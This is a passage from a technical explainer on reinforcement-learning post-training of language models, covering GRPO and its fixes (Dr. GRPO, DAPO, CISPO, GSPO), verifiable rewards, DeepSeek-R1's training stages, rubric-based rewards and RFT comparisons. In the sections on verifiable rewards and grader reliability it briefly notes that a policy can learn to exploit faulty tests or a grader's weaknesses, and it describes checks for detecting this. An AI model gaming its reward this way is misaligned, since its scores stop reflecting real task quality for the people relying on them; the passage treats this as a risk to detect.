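| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh, grade-school problems in Chinese | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH, Chinese school mathematics | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The gains on the Chinese tests are more surprising, because Shao and colleagues used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH for the reinforcement learning. All the gains are measured against the instruction-tuned model, so they show that reinforcement learning helped, but not that a group average works better than a value model.

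In a further experiment, the researchers trained the reward model on completions from the improved policy, mixed with 10 per cent of the older data. They then made that policy the new reference model and ran GRPO again. Repeating the process improved the results significantly, mainly in the first iteration.

GRPO became popular mainly through DeepSeek-R1. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, Wolfe calls it the most common optimiser for training open reasoning models on verifiable rewards. As more researchers used it on long completions, they found several defects.

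### Long wrong answers and uneven questions

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and the model's completions grew longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traced part of this growth to the factor 1/|*o*_i| in GRPO's objective. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

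Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 400. Dividing by length gives each token a coefficient of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.0015 in the long one. Training pushes the policy away from the short wrong answer more strongly, so the wrong answers it still gives tend to be long. Among right answers, short ones gain more per token than long ones.

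Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation. This multiplies the updates by 2 when half the answers are right, by about 3 when seven of eight are, and by about 8 when only one of 64 is. The objective therefore gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

The corrected version, *Dr. GRPO* (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, and it divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the completion's length.

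The researchers compared the two versions by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba, on MATH questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both versions, completions grew longer as the reward rose, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. The pattern was the same for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiment is good evidence that the length bias is real, but it provides little evidence about the effect of question weighting, because the researchers removed both terms together. Giving hard questions more weight might even be useful.

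Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. It reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, then a record for a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of this performance may come from the base model, whose average over the five benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 38.2 per cent without any training when they removed the chat template from its prompts.

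Other experiments found a length bias in the same direction. In *R²PO* (2026), the average length of wrong answers rose from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. The sample was only 100 GSM8K problems, so a difference of 14 tokens is weak evidence on its own. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a variant of SFT trained on both right and wrong answers also produced longer completions than one trained only on right answers. This suggests that the bias comes from spreading a penalty over a completion's tokens, whatever the algorithm.

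In practice, PPO can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided by the completion's length, although PPO's formula does not.

The effect of dividing by answer length depends on the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that the division made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but not for a model distilled from R1. The base model's answers to the same prompt varied much more in length, so the division gave them very different weights.

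### DAPO: wasted groups and lost exploration

When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached only 30 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 per cent DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes their fixes to GRPO.

As the policy improved, more and more groups contained only right answers. These groups gave no gradient, so the effective batch shrank and its gradient became noisier. DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that this requires extra generation. The DAPO researchers still reached the same accuracy sooner with it, and argue that the slowest completions usually determine the generation time anyway. Dynamic sampling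 can also change the balance of a mixed training set. Pardinas and colleagues note that harder subjects lose more groups to the filter, because the policy seldom succeeds at them.

Another problem was *entropy collapse*, in which the policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens and the completions in a group become nearly identical. The researchers attribute this partly to the clip. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the clip never holds it back. Unusual tokens therefore gain slowly even when they lead to right answers. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so the probability of a token that rose to the limit in each of ten rounds would grow about twelvefold instead of sixfold. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push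 some tokens' probabilities to zero.

DAPO also changes the average over tokens. It sums the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens, so a token counts as much in a long completion as in a short one. This is similar to how Dr. GRPO handles length, but DAPO still divides the advantage by the standard deviation.

The last fix is for completions that reach the length limit before they finish. Treating them as wrong penalises reasoning that may have been sound up to that point. The researchers first left these completions out of the loss, then added a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

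They added the changes one at a time. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at the exam.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out unfinished completions | 36 |
| + higher upper clip limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The full version beat DeepSeek's 47 per cent in half as many training steps. Dynamic sampling appears to have helped most, but the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of one or two points is small compared with the likely variation between training runs. Equal token weights added only one point, but the researchers say they mattered more for stability.

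### Looser clips and no KL penalty

DeepSeek used a far looser clip for R1 than DAPO did, setting ε to 10, which allows probability ratios from −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and a token keeps contributing to the update until it is eleven times as likely as when the policy generated it.

Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) addresses the same loss of gradients in another way. It keeps every token in the update and limits only the weight that the ratio gives to the token's gradient:

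$$\nabla_\theta J\propto\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

If the upper limit is 1.2 and a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.3, GRPO drops the token from the update, whereas CISPO keeps it with a weight of 1.2. This can matter for rare words such as "wait" or "however", where a completion may change course. Their probabilities are small, so a few updates can raise them by more than 20 per cent. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning presents CISPO as a remedy for unstable token ratios, especially in large mixture-of-experts models.

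Developers of reasoning models have also often removed the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long completions, follows DAPO in omitting it. The DAPO paper argues that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from where it started. Liu and colleagues add that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable however far the policy drifts. Their argument does not extend to RLHF or to the policy's behaviour on other tasks.

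### GSPO: one ratio for the whole completion

GRPO gives one reward to a completion but computes a separate ratio for each token. These ratios can vary a great deal, and the variation accumulates over a long completion. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces them with their geometric mean:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO then clips *s*_i instead of the individual ratios. Suppose the policy has become 1.5 times as likely to write "45" in the answer "2 h 45 min", which has five tokens including the end-of-turn token, and the other four probabilities stay the same. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, GRPO drops "45" from the update and keeps the rest. GSPO gives all five tokens a weight of 1.5^(1/5) = 1.08. When *s*_i is outside the range, GSPO can drop the whole completion. In a completion of 1,000 tokens, the same change to one token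 would give a ratio of 1.0004, so the clip range has to be far narrower than GRPO's to have any effect.

A main motivation for GSPO was stable training of *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. After an update, the same token may go through different experts, and its probability can jump even though the whole completion is about as likely as before. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), this could stop GRPO training from converging properly. *Routing Replay* could prevent this by making the new policy use the same experts as the old one when computing the ratios, but it takes extra memory and communication and can limit the model's capacity. GSPO removes the need for it, because the probability of a whole completion fluctuates much less than that of a single token.

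It is less clear that the new ratio itself is responsible. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with two versions of GSPO. One weighted each completion by *s*_i, and the other used *s*_i only to decide which completions to clip. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so in that setting GSPO's benefit probably came from dropping whole completions whose probability had changed too much, not from reweighting the others.

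GSPO does not solve the problem of shared credit. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one unit. The GSPO gradient derived in that paper still divides by the completion's length, so GSPO keeps the length bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

Pardinas and colleagues combined some of these repairs, using GSPO with DAPO's dynamic sampling and higher upper clip limit. They also added a length penalty that is weaker for correct answers to hard prompts, with difficulty measured by the share of correct answers in the group. Their trained model scored higher than the starting model on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, and its completions were 30 to 50 per cent shorter.

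### When is a value model still worth having?

With a value model, good and bad actions in the same failed attempt can get different advantages. Suppose an agent looks up train times, finds the right timetable, but misreads it and gets a reward of 0. GRPO gives the search and the misreading the same negative advantage. In PPO, the value model might predict a reward of 0.4 before the search and 0.8 after it. If λ is 0, the search gets an advantage of +0.4 and the misreading gets −0.8. If λ is 1, the search gets −0.4. PPO therefore gives the good action a positive advantage only if λ is low enough and the value model's predictions are accurate.

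GRPO's weakness has been most visible in search agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that GRPO training often collapses when a model makes several searches before it answers, and that PPO is comparatively stable in the same kind of system. They studied the collapse in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters that learned to answer factual questions with a search engine.

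At first the reward rose, but the probability of the correct completions did not. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability declined steadily while the reward kept rising. It then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. To check that GRPO was the cause, Deng and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of training and applied a single update for one question at a time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct completions less likely for more than half the questions.

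Part of their explanation is that every step in an answer shares the same credit. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct answer. Each of these good searches received a negative advantage because the final answer was wrong. The text returned by the search engine added to the problem, because it was unlike anything the model would have written and lowered the probability of what the model wrote next. Unlikely tokens produce larger updates, so wrong answers came to dominate the training.

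Deng and colleagues' fix needs no value model. They add a penalty that applies only when the overall probability of an action in a response falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, this improved the average result over plain GRPO by 45 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains are large partly because plain GRPO did badly. These results suggest that PPO's advantage on these tasks comes from avoiding a specific failure that developers can also prevent in other ways.

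Some agent developers still use group methods. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses GSPO throughout because token ratios can make GRPO unstable over long attempts. GSPO addresses the problem with the ratios, but it still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage.

The difficulty of sampling may be a better reason to use a value model. GRPO needs several attempts at every prompt, and an attempt at an agent task can take hours or change an environment that is hard to reset. PPO can learn from a single attempt, but its value model needs enough training to be useful. For short problems with checkable answers, where another completion takes little compute, a group average is usually the simpler choice. Lambert thinks that many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task, and that the training data matters more to the outcome than the choice of algorithm.

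## When can a computed score replace human judgement?

A short program that looks for "2 h 45 min" can score any answer to the train question. Building it doesn't require collecting comparisons, and it gives no extra reward for length. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*. It works only for tasks where a program can recognise a correct result, so researchers have also tried having language models grade answers against a checklist.

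### What a program can check

*Answer matching* compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Developers usually prompt the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the checker can find it. A literal comparison would reject "165 minutes" for the train question, so a good checker first converts both answers to a common form, here minutes.

*Unit tests* run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A *format check* tests only the layout of the response, for example whether the reasoning is between the required tags. A *proof checker* accepts a proof written in a formal language such as Lean only if every step follows from the rules. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

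For R1's reasoning training, DeepSeek used the following data, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Data | Prompts | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final answer matches the reference |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | The program passes hidden tests of correctness and speed |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | The repaired code passes the unit tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The model picks the right option |
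| Logic | 15,000 | The option or number matches the reference |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions have between four and eight options, so a random guess receives the full reward 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time.

An all-or-nothing check also gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group fails. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested how much this matters by training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. One reward required the exact wording of the reference answer, another gave partial credit for shared words, and another added a small minimum reward for well-formed answers that shared no words with the reference. The best run raised the average share of exact matches on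 seven benchmarks from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even when success was measured by exact matches.

The result comes from one small model, and the researchers chose the best checkpoints on the same benchmarks they reported. They also cite a study of larger models that found the opposite result, where a policy trained on word overlap stopped giving final answers. Partial credit would work badly on the train question too. "2 h 85 min" shares three of its four words with the reference and would score 0.75, while "165 minutes" would score 0.

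### Where the term RLVR comes from

Researchers had trained language models on checked answers before anyone called it RLVR. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the last stage of an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and replaced the reward model with a function:

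$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The optimiser was PPO, so RLVR, like RLHF, refers to the source of the reward, not the algorithm. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, consisting of GSM8K and MATH problems and instructions with checkable constraints.

RLVR produced narrow gains in the 8-billion-parameter model, which had already gone through SFT and DPO. Its score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Its average over all the benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model didn't improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5. Lambert and colleagues also found that average scores were usually lower in runs that moved further from the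 starting model.

The learned reward model still had a minor role, because PPO worked best when its value model started as a copy of a general reward model. But adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K score.

### What people still decide

People choose the problems, write or approve the tests, and decide what counts as correct. For the train question, someone has to decide whether "2.75 hours" is acceptable, and whether "nearly 3 hours" is.

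DeepSeek's programming tests show how much a computed score can depend on human work. The company collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition websites that don't publish their full tests. One of its older models, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then checked these tests against human contestants' submissions. It used correct submissions to discard invalid tests, and kept sets of tests that caught submissions known to be wrong.

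The advantage of a verifiable reward is that people make these decisions once per problem, and the program applies them to as many completions as training needs. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million completions. The program applies a faulty test just as often, and a policy may learn to exploit the fault.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from the base model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, without SFT. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, since people often leave out the steps where they check their work or reconsider. In the prompt template, they asked the model only to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own tags.

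The reward was the sum of two computed scores with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. Training ran for 10,400 GRPO steps, and at each step the policy generated 16 completions for each of 32 questions. The length limit for each completion was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when the limit doubled and both accuracy and completion length jumped.

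The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without keeping it close to the base model.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when its most common answer across several attempts was counted. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. The base model's pretraining data ran until July 2024, after the AIME exam, so it could have included the questions. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with test questions but concedes that the filter would miss a paraphrase. R1-Zero's 88.1 per cent on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, is better evidence that it hadn't simply memorised solutions. Machine mathematics has since moved well beyond school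 competitions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean.

R1-Zero's completions also grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens on some problems. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning new forms of reflection at particular stages.

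The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Longer completions contain more of most words, and the surge in "wait" came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed. The habit may not have been new, because the pretraining data contained many answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had probably seen much written-out reasoning.

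R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use in ways that did not reduce its reward. It mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and the part meant for the user typically contained only the final answer.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages and published scores for each. Codeforces results are ratings, and the rest are percentages. Aider tests code editing. AlpacaEval tests chat and, like ArenaHard, uses a language model as judge.

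| Test | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | Reasoning RL | Large SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

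For the *cold start*, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions. Annotators first rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. The new model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME, a score DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. The base model had scored 15.6 per cent, so a few thousand examples still passed on much of what R1-Zero had learned.

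The next stage used GRPO and computed rewards again, and the AIME score recovered to 74.0 per cent. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which kept the reasoning from switching between languages. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance. The IFEval score hardly changed during this stage, and the ArenaHard score fell by almost four points.

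DeepSeek then sampled solutions from this model and kept the correct ones, using DeepSeek-V3 to compare a solution with the reference answer where a rule couldn't check it. It combined about 600,000 of the correct solutions with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, software engineering and other tasks. SFT on the whole set raised the Aider score from 25.6 to 44.8 per cent, probably because of the software engineering examples.

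The final stage was another round of reinforcement learning, with general requests and the preference reward models added for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent and AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME gained less than two points. There are no separate scores for the last 400 steps, but the earlier reasoning stage had barely improved either chat benchmark, so the preference rewards are the most likely cause of the chat gains.

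Part of the ArenaHard gain may be an artefact, because DeepSeek collected its preference pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. But human votes suggest the improvement was mostly real. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers.

The computed score was enough to produce long and accurate reasoning in mathematics and code. It could also enforce tags and a single language once DeepSeek decided to measure them. DeepSeek needed demonstrations and preference rewards to teach the model to explain itself to a reader and write answers that people like. R1 was more usable than R1-Zero, but it never regained R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 71.5 per cent against R1-Zero's 75.8.

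### Rubrics as a middle ground

Many requests have no single right answer but do have features that a good answer should include. A *rubric* lists these features as separate criteria, and a language model decides whether a completion meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the decisions into a reward by taking the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

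Here *c*_j is 1 if completion *y* meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w*_j is the criterion's weight. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, this is RLVR.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

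- Essential (weight 1): apply the formula; recommend about 150.
- Important (weight 0.7): explain why the first dose is partial; show the calculation and then the adjustment; use the patient's data.
- Optional (weight 0.3): interpret the base deficit, a measure of the acidosis.
- Pitfall (weight 0.9): avoid recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk.

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer of only "about 150" meets two criteria and scores 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. An answer that applies the formula, discusses the patient's data and base deficit, and then recommends all 780 scores 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. A fixed sum can rank a dangerous answer above a terse but safe one. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which allows the grader to let one failure decide the mark.

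Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO and tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out conversations for the version with a single score.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0 |
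| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric by people | 34.8 |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. Showing it to the grader without any rubric added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without it did hardly better than showing the answer alone. The method still needs expert knowledge, but a model can turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as people can. The same model, GPT-4o mini, graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. Rubric training also improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, by up to 7 per cent (relative) over training on an overall mark. That test is multiple choice, so learning what the grader scores highly explains little of this gain.

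Partial credit is especially useful for agents, which may do most of a long task correctly and still fail. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks using tools such as databases, calendars and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each attempt, and the reward was the share of essential criteria met. An attempt that met three of five criteria earned 0.6, so the training signal distinguished it from one that met none.

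On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of such tasks, the share of attempts that met at least three-quarters of the criteria rose from 7.7 to 17.3 per cent. The trained model also repeated fewer calls and more often stopped when it had finished. These are large relative gains, but from a low base, and Scale, the company behind the experiment, was promoting the training data. MCP Atlas also scores by rubric, so the result does not show whether a user would have been satisfied with the work.

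### Do the graders hold up?

A computed score can replace human judgement only if it agrees with expert judgement and continues to agree after the policy has been trained to maximise it. Most of the available evidence concerns agreement before that training.

The most direct checks against human judgement come from medicine. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a doctor labelled 200 of the grader's decisions on individual criteria. The doctor's labels agreed more with GPT-4.1, which graded the final benchmark, than with the 8-billion-parameter model that graded during training. The researchers considered the smaller model good enough for estimating rewards, but one doctor labelling 200 decisions is a small test. The rubrics also had errors, and filtering them against the original case reports removed 11.6 per cent of the criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics drafted by a model improved the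 policy, and that it improved further when physicians edited the drafts. It attributes the further gain to the physicians fixing ambiguous and wrongly specified criteria.

The evidence for writing is mixed. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a language-model judge with a carefully optimised prompt generally produced better writing models than a conventional reward model did, even though the judge returned only 0 or 1. But outperforming a reward model shows little if the judge rewards the same clichés. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current graders fail to recognise expert human writing, and warns that training on their scores will produce more of the bland text they score highly.

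Both *Aligning Autoresearch* and *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, respond by bringing human texts back into the process. *POLARIS* compared stories by people and by models to find faults worth penalising, such as predictable plots. *Aligning Autoresearch* goes further and learns the rubric itself. Its method gives a model the opening of an expert text, has it write a continuation, and searches for criteria that score the human continuation higher. It then trains the policy on those criteria and repeats the search until it can no longer find a difference. Humans still exercise judgement by choosing which texts to imitate, as they do in SFT.

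Establishing whether a grader stays reliable during training is harder. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instructions with about seven expert criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. A check with a second grader also showed a gain, but because it used newly generated answers too, it couldn't show how much the gain depended on the original grader.

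*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a cleaner test. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another family score the same answers. If one grader is more lenient, its scores are higher by a constant amount, so the warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the stronger model's score falls. This test can detect a policy that has learned to exploit one grader's weaknesses, such as giving too much credit to answers that are long or praise themselves. If both models share a weakness, their scores would rise together, so somebody has to read the answers to find it.

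Developers can use different kinds of reward for different data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining program checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. This doesn't contradict the noisy results that Lambert and colleagues got from combining rewards, because they had added a reward model's score to mathematics problems that the checker had already graded.

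## What does reinforcement learning add to supervised fine-tuning?

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with SFT are often hard to interpret because the prompts, the completions and the amount of computation all differ. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on a model's own correct completions, allows a closer comparison because it can use the same prompts and checker as GRPO.

### The same prompts and the same checker

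Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The task was to carry out a chain of operations on whole numbers. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them, replace each with its remainder after division by 7, subtract 9 and give the most frequent result. The answer is −9, which a program can check exactly.

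The training prompts came in three sets: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so the curated set contains the prompts GRPO could learn from at the start of training. If GRPO's advantage came mainly from skipping uninformative prompts, RFT should gain much of it by training on the curated set.

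RFT sampled 192 completions per prompt from the base model in a single round and trained on the correct ones. GRPO sampled eight completions for each of eight prompts at each of its 300 steps. For each set of prompts, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the results.

On 300 new problems, GRPO with the curated prompts scored 77.8 per cent and RFT 66.9, compared with 67.3 for the base model. GRPO also led by 8.4 points with the easy prompts and 9.2 with the mixed ones, where both methods used the same number of samples. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that curation would close most of the gap, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set.

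The table gives more results. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most probable token, and "sampled" is the average over eight random completions. The last two rows are control runs in which GRPO's reward ignored correctness.

| Training | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 | 88.0 |
| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
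| RFT in three rounds, curated prompts | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 | 92.1 |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| GRPO, reward for stating an answer | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 85.0 |

Most of GRPO's gain came from the hardest third of the test problems. The base model solved 29.0 per cent of these, the RFT models between 23.3 and 29.7 per cent, and the GRPO models between 40.7 and 58.0 per cent. One likely reason is that RFT trains mostly on solutions to easy problems. If the base model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, 192 samples of each give about 173 correct solutions to the first and four to the second. In the mixed set, only 595 of RFT's 7,961 training solutions were for hard problems. GRPO samples every prompt equally, and because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a rare correct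 solution gets a large advantage.

The three-round version of RFT sampled from the newest model in each round. It recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points between RFT and GRPO, so fresh samples may account for about 30 per cent of the gap. This estimate is rough because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from several differences that Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate: learning from failures, comparing answers within a group, drawing new samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate and more samples.

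The study tested one synthetic task and one small model, with three random seeds per method. It doesn't show that GRPO beats every kind of filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry cites Xiong and colleagues (2025), who found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO. Their method sampled from the current policy at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems.

### What pass@k measures

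With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems, slightly more than any of the trained models. This measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, because the probability of failing every time is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent.

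Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@64 falls. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves eight of them in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 72 per cent, but its pass@64 falls from 96 to 80 per cent.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by sampling *n* completions, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the *c* correct ones:

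$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* completions drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With two correct completions out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 per cent.

For large *k*, pass@k can also count lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. A high pass@k in mathematics is therefore good evidence of ability only if somebody has checked the reasoning. This is less of a problem in programming, because a random program almost never passes the tests.

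### Reliability or new ability?

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO made a model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not improve its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This suggested that training made correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence came from one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks.

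Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern much more widely. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, than the trained version did. The trend was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

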